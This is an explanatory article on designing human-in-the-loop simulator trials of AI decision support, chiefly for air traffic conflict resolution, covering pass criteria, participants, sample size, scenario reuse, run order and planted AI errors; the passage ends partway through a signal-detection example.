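# Human-in-the-loop simulation trials of AI decision support in safety-critical work

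## What is tested when people work with an AI in a simulator

In a human-in-the-loop simulation trial, real people do their task in a simulated setting, and their actions change what happens next. Researchers use such trials to test decision support, meaning systems that detect problems or propose actions while a human operator remains responsible. The operator may be an air traffic controller, a doctor, a plant operator or a ship's officer. Nobody gets hurt if the system or the operator fails, so a trial can take place early, while designers can still change the system cheaply. The method suits air traffic control because controllers already learn their job on simulators. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-month basic course at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services, in which every trainee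 works through about 30 simulator exercises.

### The course of a run

In a typical run of an air traffic trial, a controller sits at a radar screen showing a piece of real or invented airspace. Aircraft symbols move across it, each labelled with a callsign, heading, altitude and speed. The controller uses a simulated radio channel to tell an aircraft to turn. A pseudo-pilot at another desk, who flies many of the simulated aircraft at once, answers and enters the new heading, and the aircraft turns.

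Some minutes into the run, the system detects that two aircraft at the same altitude will pass too close to each other. The AI proposes one specific action, called an advisory, such as "turn this aircraft 15 degrees right". The controller can send it unchanged, alter it or refuse it. If the controller changes the turn to 20 degrees, the aircraft turns 20 degrees, the gap between the pair widens, and a third aircraft may now be in the way. The rest of the run depends on that choice, so a controller who chose differently would have had a different run.

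During the run, the simulator's server logs aircraft movements and controller actions, and an observer may take notes from behind the controller. Afterwards, the controller discusses the run with the researchers and fills in questionnaires, typically on workload (the mental effort the task demanded) and situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next).

Real trials vary this pattern. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, controllers sent instructions as data messages, so there were no pseudo-pilots. As soon as a controller executed or rejected an advisory, the simulation paused and the controller rated how far they agreed with it, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. The pause captures the controller's judgement while it is fresh, but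 it also interrupts the work. In the European project JARVIS, software played both the pilots and the neighbouring sectors. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes eight experienced controllers working with three set-ups: a tool that only detected conflicts, the same tool with advisories learned from controllers' past behaviour, and the same tool with advisories based on expert judgement. The French civil aviation school ENAC (2025) held a dry run in March that year and hosted the session later that month.

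### The air traffic control behind the cases

The controller in these runs is an executive controller, who keeps the aircraft in one sector (a block of airspace) separated over the next several minutes. In the en-route trials described here, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will be closer than both limits at the same time.

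Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude and will be 2 miles apart at their closest point of approach (CPA), the moment when they are nearest each other. Climbing one of them by 1,000 feet early enough removes the conflict, however close their symbols come on the screen. A turn that widens the gap to 7 miles also removes it, and 7 miles is then the "target CPA" of the solution. Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS trainees learn to leave aircraft on paths that will stay safe even if no further instruction follows, and that how much margin to add above the minimum separation is partly a matter of personal style.

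A flow manager compares the next day's expected traffic with the capacity of each sector and looks for hotspots, where demand exceeds capacity by too much. The European project TAPAS set that threshold at 110 per cent of capacity. To relieve a hotspot, the manager can hold some flights on the ground for a while or cap their altitude so that they pass beneath the crowded sector. The United States is also bringing AI into service for this broader kind of planning. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a contract in June for software that balances demand with capacity. One part of the package, a planning tool called SMART, was scheduled for first deployment in September. FLYING reported that human controllers would remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

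Trials also vary in how much the system does by itself. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, use the scale from the European master plan for air traffic management (ATM). At automation levels 1 and 2 the human initiates every action, with more system support at level 2. At level 3 the system acts and the human monitors. For example, a level 2 tool can propose a 15-degree turn and wait for the controller to act, whereas a level 3 tool issues the turn while the controller monitors. The same simulator can test both arrangements. Mercer and Prevôt describe a two-week NASA simulation from 2012 that tested four divisions of labour, from near current practice to almost full automation, in which the ground system found the conflicts, issued the solutions and alerted the controller only to exceptional circumstances.

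### Why a test of the algorithm is not enough

When an AI advises an operator on air traffic conflicts, the aircraft's movements depend on the operator as well as the advice, and they can differ considerably from what the AI recommended. A developer could test the algorithm more cheaply without operators, by running it on thousands of recorded conflicts and counting how many it solves, but this would measure only the quality of the advice.

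Westin and colleagues compared the separation each advisory aimed for with the separation the controller actually achieved. In one of their Italian scenarios, an optimising algorithm aimed for 7.7 miles at the closest point. When the display gave its fullest account of the advisory, the nine controllers whose usual margins were nearest to 7.7 miles changed the distance by a median of zero, while the other nine changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. Both groups had the same conflict, algorithm and on-screen information, but the aircraft ended up on different paths. Scoring the algorithm alone would not have shown this difference.

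Workload is even harder to predict from the software. A European project named CODA built a system that forecasts when a controller will be overloaded and offers to hand some flights over to an AI. Four controllers tried it in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports no significant change in mental workload, although each flight handed over should have left them one fewer to handle. Bonelli's explanation is that the controllers were still learning the system and also had to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. Four people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the need to monitor the AI's aircraft would remain in a larger trial.

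In an older American trial, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013) gave conflict advisories to twelve working controllers. The controllers solved potential conflicts quickly with the advisories and mostly liked them, but their workload and the time and distance flown by the aircraft did not change. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reports in *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) that human controllers sharing tasks with its digital controller in simulation handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the present maximum for a sector. That figure is the best case, and testing the humans or the digital controller alone would not have produced it.

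### Other meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" has at least two other common uses, both of which appear in writing about AI safety. In machine learning it usually means that people help to build the model by labelling data or correcting its outputs during training. In writing on oversight it means that a person approves or can stop what an AI does in live work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes such an arrangement for air traffic control, in which a controller may accept a recommendation, check it with pilots or supervisors, or temporarily switch off particular AI functions and return to manual procedures. A trial is one way to test whether such an arrangement works, for instance whether a busy controller notices a bad recommendation in time.

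Carvell and colleagues call their method human-in-the-loop, but in their assessments the AI controls the simulated traffic alone while instructors watch and grade it. Because the instructors do not affect the traffic, the definition used here makes this expert assessment rather than a trial. The difference can be small in practice. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator from the same British research project, Project Bluebird, in which controllers can take over individual aircraft in the middle of a run, so that the traffic responds to a person again.

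### Transparency and explanation

Much of what a trial can teach is about the display. Transparency is how far the display lets the operator see what the AI has detected, what it proposes and why. An explanation, which gives the reason the AI produced a particular output, is one way to provide transparency. In the example of the 15-degree turn, a display that marks the two aircraft, the minutes left and the predicted distance shows the problem without describing the AI's reasoning. Adding a note that a left turn would have led towards a third aircraft would provide an explanation.

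Researchers define transparency and explainability differently. Westin and colleagues define transparency as the degree to which a system makes its internal processes apparent to the operator, which is close to the usage here. Valle and colleagues instead treat transparency as a step beyond explainability, the ability to put explanations into a form that people with different expertise can follow. Yet their tool for executive controllers had no explanation component. It showed the facts of each conflict and the possible solutions, which they describe as transparency. A comparison of two trials that both "tested transparency" should therefore start with what the operators were shown.

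### Where a trial fits among other tests

Verification checks whether a new system meets its specification. The conflict detector in TAPAS, for example, had to project each flight ten minutes ahead and flag any pair that would break the separation minima. An engineer can check this against recorded flights without involving a controller. Trials are for validation, which checks whether the concept works for its users, so European projects call them "validation exercises".

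A system can pass the first check and fail the second. Hah and colleagues report that a controller worked around an advisory that recommended the wrong altitude for the aircraft's direction of flight. (Aircraft flying in opposite directions normally keep to different altitudes.) Such an advisory would still meet a specification that covered only the distance between the two aircraft in conflict.

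Validation can begin before there is an AI to verify. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) provides for a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a second controller plays the AI from another console with a copy of the display. This can show whether controllers are willing to hand over flights and how they divide their attention afterwards, but not how a real algorithm would fail, because the person playing the AI will make a controller's mistakes. That limitation is acceptable for a project self-rated at level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, but would not be much higher on the scale.

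Tests on recorded data usually come before a trial. They are fast and repeatable, and they cover far more traffic than any group of controllers could work through. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that NATS made ten million historical flight records available to the developers in Project Bluebird. But once an advisory has turned an aircraft, the recording no longer shows what would happen next, so a simulator has to generate it.

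After simulator trials, the AI can be tested on live traffic, at first without controlling it. In shadow mode, the AI receives real-time data from the operations room but sends its instructions only to digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Project Bluebird planned such a test for 2026, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (January 2026) still lists it among the project's aims. Shadow mode adds real weather, pilots and unexpected events. It complements a simulator trial but cannot replace one, because nobody on duty acts on what the AI proposes. Only supervised live use tests an operator's response to the AI in real conditions, where mistakes have consequences.

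Other fields use the same method. In medicine, doctors examine a simulated patient, either a mannequin or a case on a screen, and choose a treatment with an AI's recommendation shown alongside the usual charts. In nuclear power, crews work through plant faults in a replica control room while a support tool suggests a diagnosis or the next step of a procedure. In shipping, officers steer through simulated traffic on a mock ship's bridge while a tool suggests course changes to avoid collisions.

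## Designing the trial

A trial is worth running only if its results could change what somebody does next, so the design starts from a decision. In an invented example, an air traffic provider owns an AI that proposes turns to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and must decide whether to add explanations to the display before controllers use the tool on live traffic. The provider can spare 18 controllers for a day each. Each controller works six runs, one for each combination of three displays (today's tools, the AI without explanations, the AI with explanations) and two traffic loads (light and heavy).

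If the provider had been deciding whether to buy the AI at all, it could have dropped one of the three displays and used those runs for the other two. If it plans to add the explanations whatever the result, it doesn't need to run the trial.

### The question and the pass criteria

A usable question specifies the operators, the task, the comparison and the outcome. For the invented trial, it could be whether en-route controllers resolve conflicts sooner when the AI explains its advisories than when it does not. Research projects often address broader questions. Westin and colleagues ran their trial for a European project named MAHALO. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, MAHALO settled on the question of how transparency and strategic conformance (how closely the AI's solution matches the one the controller would have chosen) affect controllers' understanding,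 trust, acceptance, workload and performance, and how the two factors interact. That question suits research into how controllers react, but a provider could not base a purchase on it because it sets no pass mark for the tool.

Nuclear power has explicit rules about such levels. In its review guidance, NUREG-0711 (2012), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a plant's owner to name the pass/fail measures for every scenario in advance, and it rejects plans that leave the method to be worked out later. Other measures are diagnostic. They help explain a failure but don't determine whether the trial passes. The NRC recognises four grounds for setting a criterion, and the invented trial could use them all.

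| Ground for the criterion | Criterion in the invented trial |
| --- | --- |
| Engineering requirement | No pair of aircraft comes closer than the separation minima |
| Benchmark (a current system that counts as acceptable) | Workload is at most 5 points higher than with today's tools, on a 100-point scale |
| Norm (results from many earlier systems) | Situation awareness scores fall within the range of earlier tools in the same simulator |
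| Expert judgement | Explanations save at least 5 seconds in response time, the smallest gain that instructors consider worth paying for |

Writing the criteria down first helps stop the provider from reading too much into a favourable result. Suppose it compares every pair of displays on seven measures, which makes 21 comparisons. Even if the displays made no difference, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level would be about two in three. Readers should be suspicious of a report that leads with one such result on a measure nobody had singled out beforehand. European projects guard against this with a validation plan. According to CORDIS, TAPAS wrote its plan as a separate document covering scope, criteria and human measures. A validation report from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme,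 summarises the plan's objectives, success criteria and assumptions so that readers can check the results against them.

The criteria also have to specify where the burden of proof lies. O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, argue that validation should start from the assumption that performance is unacceptable, and that the trial has to overturn it. Suppose the limit on added workload is 5 points, and workload comes out 2 points higher with the AI than with today's tools, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, which could be mistaken for a pass. Under O'Hara and Wachtel's rule the tool has not passed, because an increase of 8 points, which is over the limit, is still plausible. If the starting assumption were that performance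 is acceptable, a small and noisy trial would favour the design, because problems are harder to detect with fewer participants.

### The comparison

Three displays let the provider separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanations. A trial that compared only today's tools with the fully explained AI would measure the combined effect, and the provider might pay for explanations that contributed nothing. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses under four conditions: no aid, information on what other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with an explanation. The information on other doctors' choices is a useful addition because any suggestion may pull a doctor's choice towards it, whether or not an AI produced it. Adding an equivalent display to the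 invented trial would require two more runs per controller.

The baseline should include everything the operator has at work today. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a deliberately difficult test, the doctors without the AI had no external diagnostic aids. Doctors in a real clinic can look things up, so some of the measured benefit may come from having any aid at all. *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* has a more informative baseline. Its 102 doctors assessed patients with no decision support, with conventional automated support and with AI support, so readers can see what the AI adds to older software.

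Suppose a provider's air traffic controllers already have a tool like VERA, which predicts how close a chosen pair of aircraft will come and is in use at the Maastricht control centre. The simulator team leaves the tool out of the baseline because it is laborious to rebuild, but both AI displays show the predicted distance. Response times are 8 seconds shorter with the AI. Some or all of that gain may come from the distance readout, which the controllers already have at work. The TAPAS baseline had a similar gap. Typical signs of such a gap are that controllers ask for the missing tool and perform worse in the baseline than they do on similar traffic at work.

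Every measure must also apply to every display. Westin and colleagues timed controllers from the moment an advisory appeared, which worked because every run had one. Today's tools give no advisory, so the invented trial has to start timing at a point common to all three displays, such as six minutes before the two aircraft would be closest.

### Who takes part

Licensed operators bring the habits and standards of the real job, and the NRC prefers them to training staff or engineers, but they are scarce. Westin and colleagues had three hours with each controller in the main experiment, so they used only two scenarios.

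Instructors are easier to book than working controllers, know the simulator and can say clearly what they dislike. But they may handle little live traffic, and they have watched so many exercises that they may spot a scripted conflict early. If they do, their performance will be close to perfect with every display, leaving little for the AI to improve.

Students are more plentiful than working controllers. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* describes a study in which nine controller trainees solved conflicts in short en-route scenarios. Trainees can show whether a display is legible and whether people misread it. But they have had little time to form their own way of solving conflicts, so whether they accept an advisory is weak evidence of whether working controllers would. By contrast, the Italian controllers in Westin and colleagues' trial had an average of 21 years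 of experience.

Using retired controllers is a compromise that avoids taking working controllers off shift. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used six retired controllers who had worked in civilian approach control within the past 15 years, but never in the Phoenix airspace they had to manage. Unfamiliar airspace takes more effort to manage, so their workload ratings are probably higher than a local controller's would be.

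Mixing experience levels helps only if the comparison stays fair. *Bridging the experience gap* randomly assigned junior anaesthetists to groups and added senior ones as a reference. Comparing the junior groups with each other tests the AI. The gap between juniors and seniors also reflects years of practice and other differences between them, so it can show how far the juniors are from senior performance but not whether the AI helped the seniors.

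Volunteers may be unrepresentative, and O'Hara and Wachtel advise against relying on them alone. Of the 38 intensive-care physicians in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 21 per cent had some involvement or experience in AI research, which is surely more than in an average hospital. The researchers recorded this, so an analyst can check whether those doctors account for the result. The NRC would also exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their skill. A trial of a personalised AI cannot follow all of this advice, because the AI must first learn from the people who will later use it.

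In the invented trial, the provider recruits six licensed controllers from each of three experience bands and asks managers not to choose their favourites.

### How many people

All 18 controllers work with all three displays, so each person's performance on one display is compared with their own performance on the others. This within-participant design removes the large differences in speed and caution between controllers from the comparison. A trial with a separate group for each display would need far more people to reach the same precision.

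Power is the probability that a trial detects a difference of a given size if it really exists. To calculate it for the effect of explanations, subtract each controller's average response time without explanations from the average with them. The mean of these 18 differences, divided by their standard deviation, is the standardised difference, d. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number of people needed is approximately

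n ≈ 7.85/d² + 2

Here 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. The trial needs 18 people if d = 0.7 and about 90 if d = 0.3. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives 52 people for an effect of d = 0.4, which he considers a good first guess at the smallest effect of interest in psychology.

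If the differences between controllers have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the invented trial, with 18 controllers, can reliably detect a saving of 7 seconds. It has only about an even chance of detecting the 5-second saving the instructors wanted to know about, and the provider would need 34 controllers to detect that reliably. The trial would miss a true saving of 3 seconds about four times in five.

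Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 18 people, a result reaches significance only if the observed standardised difference is at least 0.5. If the true value is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates it by at least two-thirds. Brysbaert shows that a small pilot is also a poor basis for calculating the sample size, because results from small studies vary so widely. Across studies of about 20 people that compared the vocabularies of old and young adults, the standardised difference ranged from −1.5 to 2.5.

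A provider that cannot find 34 controllers can record more conflicts per display and average them, which reduces the noise within each person. Averaging will not help if the display's real benefit varies widely between controllers. Naming one main comparison in advance takes less effort and avoids a correction for multiple tests. If all three pairs of displays counted equally, the standard correction would raise the smallest detectable difference from 0.7 to a little over 0.8.

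Testing whether explanations help more in heavy traffic takes far more controllers than testing whether they help on average. Langenberg, Janczyk and colleagues (2022), in *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations*, explain how to reduce such an interaction to one number per person, here each controller's time saving in heavy traffic minus the saving in light traffic, and test whether those numbers differ from zero. If explanations save 6 seconds in heavy traffic and 4 in light, the average saving is 5 seconds but the interaction is only 2, and it is twice as noisy if most of the noise comes from variation between runs. The standardised difference falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the number of controllers needed rises from 34 to nearly 800. For a small three-way interaction in an online experiment, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026)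 required 340 participants, at £1.30 each. No air traffic provider can match that with licensed controllers, so the invented trial should use its two traffic loads to check that the tool works in both, and describe the interaction without testing it.

The trial is also too small to rule out rare failures. The 18 controllers complete a total of 36 runs with each display. If none of those runs contains a loss of separation, the true rate could still be as high as 8 per cent of runs. The trial can therefore show that a design fails the engineering requirement in the table, but it cannot show that a design is safe.

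### Scenarios

Designers can use recorded traffic, borrow exercises from a training course or create scenarios for the trial. Recordings include unusual flights that designers might not think to invent, but a useful conflict may take a long time to appear. The simulator in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* offers real traffic and the regulator-certified exercises from the basic training course, with adjustable density, conflict geometry and weather. Training exercises have a known difficulty, though recent trainees and instructors may remember them. In *AirTrafficGen* (2025), language models write new scenarios and adapt old ones on request, so variants take little effort to produce. Someone still has to check them, since Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one of the benchmarks with 30 aircraft.

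Counting aircraft is a poor way to match scenarios for difficulty. *AirTrafficGen* notes that controllers find the task much easier when they can separate aircraft by altitude, so two scenarios with 15 aircraft each can differ widely in difficulty if only one has free altitudes above the conflict. The best check is to try the scenarios on people who will not take part in the trial. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, three doctors designed six simulated patients and piloted them on colleagues, whose judgements of safe or unsafe matched the intended rating 93 per cent of the time.

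The choice of scenarios also limits which effects the analyst can separate. Pang and colleagues used light traffic (up to 6 aircraft), heavy traffic (up to 21), and heavy traffic with four scripted events, including a lost radio link and a change of runway. No light-traffic run included such events, so the analyst can estimate their effect in heavy traffic but not whether they would have mattered as much in light traffic.

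#### Using the same traffic again

A fair comparison of displays gives controllers the same problem with each one, but a controller who recognises the problem will remember the answer. Researchers usually disguise the repeated scenarios. Westin and colleagues invented a roughly octagonal sector that they could rotate to make a familiar scenario unrecognisable. Rotating the map doesn't change the problem, since two aircraft that cross at 68 degrees still cross at 68 degrees. New callsigns and waypoint names also help to hide the repetition.

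Rotating the map can leave some aircraft at altitudes that are wrong for their new direction of flight, which an experienced controller will notice. The designer also has to rotate the wind to match. Real airspace can't be rotated because controllers know it by heart, so the designer has to change callsigns, shift the timing and replace the aircraft that play no part in the conflict instead. If controllers still recognize a repeated scenario, they will respond faster the second and third time they see it, whichever display they are using.

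Using different scenarios avoids repetition, but the scenarios can differ in difficulty. *Comparison of the ArtekMed mixed reality teleconsultation system* used four medical scenarios once each instead of repeating two, a choice informed by experience in an earlier study. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a simulation of drone control, used two scenarios of matched difficulty, one with the support tool and one without, and tested whether the choice of scenario affected the results.

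The invented trial has one light and one heavy scenario, each in three disguises. If a disguise always appeared with the same display, any flaw in the disguise would look like an effect of the display. The provider therefore varies the pairing from controller to controller, so each disguise appears equally often with each display.

#### Many short runs or a few long ones

Westin and colleagues first recorded how controllers solved conflicts by themselves. Each scenario contained one conflict and lasted two and a half minutes at double speed. A controller solved 36 of these in a session, which took 90 minutes in total. Pang and colleagues used 25-minute runs, and only three of those would fit in the same time.

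Short runs give many comparable observations, because every controller meets the same conflict in the same traffic. But controllers start with traffic they didn't arrange, have no time to tire, and soon learn that every run contains exactly one conflict. A poor turn may also have no consequences, because the run ends before the aircraft reaches any others. Long runs leave time for those consequences to appear, but each controller's early choices change the later traffic, so after 15 minutes no two controllers face quite the same problem.

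Short runs are better for judging how people respond to an advisory, but they are a weak basis for assessing workload. The invented trial uses 25-minute runs with three scripted conflicts each, spaced so that one ends before the next begins. This gives 18 conflicts per controller and 324 in total. The analysis must account for the fact that conflicts within a run are not independent.

#### Traffic that trained the AI

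Traffic used to train the AI must not reappear in the trial. A model can reproduce a good solution to a conflict from its training data and still do badly on a new one. Its advice would then be better in the simulator than in service, controllers would accept it more often, and the trial would overstate both the quality of the AI and controllers' willingness to use it. Rotating the map does not solve this, because a model that works from the relative positions of aircraft may treat the rotated conflict as the old one.

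Both scenarios in MAHALO's main experiment reused traffic from the session that had supplied the training data. This made sense because the experiment tested how controllers react to a solution that resembles their own, which required knowing what each of them had done in the same conflict. However, the resulting acceptance rates give little indication of how well a personalised model would match its controller in new traffic.

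If the trial uses recorded flights, the safest approach is to set aside whole weeks before training begins. The same flight often operates every day on much the same route, so randomly splitting individual conflicts would put near-copies in both the training data and the trial. Adjusting the AI after watching it on the trial scenarios creates the same problem. A simple test is to run the AI on fresh traffic without controllers. This is quick on a simulator like the British one, which can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed. If the AI solves clearly fewer conflicts on the fresh traffic than in the trial scenarios, the trial scenarios were too familiar.

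### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the real task, equipment and pressures. For the final test of a control room, the NRC wants high fidelity in every respect: the look and function of the displays, the light and noise in the room, and the completeness, accuracy and timing of the data. An early trial of a decision aid cannot reproduce all of this and seldom needs to, but an omission matters if it favours one of the displays being compared.

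MAHALO's simulator could model wind and delays in pilots' responses, but the project left some of its features unused to keep experimental control. If the invented trial leaves out pilot delay, aircraft turn the moment the controller clicks, so even a rather late advisory still works. If data messages replace radio, controllers may spend the time they would have spent talking on reading explanations. Both omissions make the AI with explanations look better than it would in real work. Office lighting, by contrast, probably affects all three displays alike.

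Medical trials show that realism limits how many cases each doctor can work through. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations*, each doctor worked through 12 cases in the main experiment, on screens that resembled a hospital's electronic records. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, each doctor saw six patients in a physical simulation, with a mannequin to examine and an experimenter playing the nurse. The screen version gives a better estimate of how advice shifts a dose, but researchers need the physical simulation to learn whether a doctor looks at the AI's screen while a nurse is waiting for an answer.

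### Training before the runs

Controllers come to a trial with years of experience using today's tools, but they have used the AI for only an hour. If training is too short, they keep improving with the AI from run to run while their performance with today's tools stays flat, so the trial underrates the AI. Bonelli suspected a similar effect in the CODA trial.

The NRC's remedy is to train people until their performance changes little from one run to the next, and to test for this before the trial begins. The training should resemble what operators would receive in service and must not use the trial scenarios. The intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* all had the same four practice cases. That may be enough for choosing a dose on a screen, but it is hardly enough for learning a new way of managing traffic. In the invented trial, controllers practise until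 their median response time stays within 10 per cent over three successive practice runs. Anyone who has not met this standard after 90 minutes still takes part, and the analyst marks their data.

Less training can be justified if the provider wants to know whether people can understand the display without instruction. The evidence for that is their first reactions, which can't be observed once they have practised. This is a separate question and needs different participants.

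Before the main trial, the team runs a pilot study with a separate group of controllers. They use it to check that the instructions are clear and that the logs record what they should. Whoever briefs the participants should keep to one script, since testers who hope for a certain result can influence people with small cues.

### The order of runs

If every controller began with today's tools and finished with the explained AI, the effect of the display would be hard to separate from practice and fatigue. For example, if controllers became one second faster with every run, explanations in runs 5 and 6 would appear to save 2 seconds compared with the plain AI in runs 3 and 4, even if nobody read them. Randomizing the order would balance these effects in a large trial, but with 18 people the orders can easily be unbalanced.

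A Latin square solves this by giving every condition each position equally often. A good square also accounts for carryover, the effect of one condition on the run that follows it. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call a design balanced if each condition comes immediately before every other condition the same number of times. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a language experiment, used a balanced square known as a Williams design. The Williams design for the invented trial is shown below, with T for today's tools, A for the AI without explanations and E for the AI with explanations.

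| Controllers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | T light | A heavy | A light | E light | E heavy | T heavy |
| 4–6 | A heavy | E light | T light | T heavy | A light | E heavy |
| 7–9 | E light | T heavy | A heavy | E heavy | T light | A light |
| 10–12 | T heavy | E heavy | E light | A light | A heavy | T light |
| 13–15 | E heavy | A light | T heavy | T light | E light | A heavy |
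| 16–18 | A light | T light | E heavy | A heavy | T heavy | E light |

Each of the six conditions appears once in every row and once in every column, and each of the 30 possible transitions between conditions occurs once. Three controllers work each order, one from each band of experience. The number of controllers has to be a multiple of six, and losing even one upsets the balance. Westin and colleagues had to discard the data of two of their 34 controllers, so it is wise to have reserves who can take over a vacant order.

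With the square, controllers have to switch displays after most runs. Keeping both runs with each display together would be easier on them, and is a reasonable choice if the displays differ so much that they press the wrong buttons after a switch.

Carryover that works in only one direction can bias the results even when the order of conditions is balanced. Controllers who have read the explanations may understand how the AI behaves and then do better with the plain display too, while using the plain display first may not teach them anything comparable. If so, the trial will underestimate the benefit of explanations. Drug trials pause between treatments to let the first drug leave the body, but a pause would not solve this problem because controllers cannot unlearn an explanation. In the square above, nine controllers first use the AI without explanations and nine first use it with them,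 so the analyst can check whether the plain display works better for people who have already seen the explanations. If it does, the cleanest remaining evidence comes from each controller's first run with the AI, but comparing these two groups of nine has 80 per cent power only for a standardised difference of about 1.4.

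## Including runs in which the AI is wrong

If every advisory in the hypothetical trial is sound, a controller who accepts them all unread does as well as one who checks each turn against the traffic, and probably finishes sooner. The provider would see high acceptance rates, short response times and high trust ratings, but would not know whether the same controllers would reject an advisory that turned one aircraft toward another.

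Trust is an attitude, while appropriate reliance is the behaviour of accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A trial in which the advice is always right can reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a simulation of academic advising, the AI was correct every time it intervened. The researchers list this as a limitation and suspect it helps explain why trust in the AI barely differed between conditions.

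### Kinds of planned failure

The remedy is to plan some failures and script them into the runs. Four kinds cover most of what an operator might face.

| Planned failure | In the invented trial | A good response | What to log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advisory | The proposed turn resolves the conflict but sends the aircraft towards a third one | The controller rejects or changes the turn | The controller's choice, and the distance from the third aircraft |
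| Missed problem | The AI gives no alert for one of the three conflicts | The controller finds and resolves it unprompted | Minutes left when the controller acts |
| Silent loss of function | The AI stops receiving altitude updates, but its display looks normal | The controller notices and stops using the advice | Minutes, and advisories accepted, before that point |
| Announced loss of function | A banner states that advisories are unavailable | The controller carries on with today's tools | Time to the next sound instruction, and workload |

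Wrong advisories test for errors of commission, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines as following incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. Problems the AI misses test for errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Users of older automated systems made both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a trial that plants only wrong advisories is incomplete. To measure omission, the provider also has to run the same conflict with today's tools. If controllers find the conflict with five minutes left using those tools, but with only three minutes left when the AI misses it, the AI has made them less watchful.

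An announced failure tests how well operators recover, but it is little use for testing whether they were paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and sometimes it failed the checks, with a comment pointing to the fault. Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. TAPAS also included runs in which its AI malfunctioned.

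A planned error should resemble one the real AI makes, and tests on recorded traffic are the obvious source of examples. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists two plausible errors for air traffic control: the AI solves one conflict but creates another, or it lacks information that the controller has. In both cases the controller has some way to spot the mistake. If nothing on the screen or in the controller's knowledge reveals the error, the trial should not count accepting the advisory as over-reliance. A safe but inelegant turn is not an error either. Controllers often reject safe advisories because they prefer another solution, which is under-reliance only in a technical sense.

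### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

Suppose that controllers using the AI without explanations accept 90 per cent of correct advisories and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and that with explanations they accept 95 per cent and 60 per cent. Acceptance rises by 5 percentage points for correct advisories and by 20 for wrong ones, so higher acceptance alone doesn't show that the explanations helped.

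Signal detection theory separates two things that determine such figures. One is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, written d′), and the other is how much evidence the person wants before saying yes (the criterion, c). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

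Here a hit means accepting a correct advisory, and a false alarm means accepting a wrong one. The function z converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.90) = 1.28.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advisories accepted (H) | 90%, z = 1.28 | 95%, z = 1.64 |
| Wrong advisories accepted (F) | 40%, z = −0.25 | 60%, z = 0.25 |
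| d′ | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.95 |

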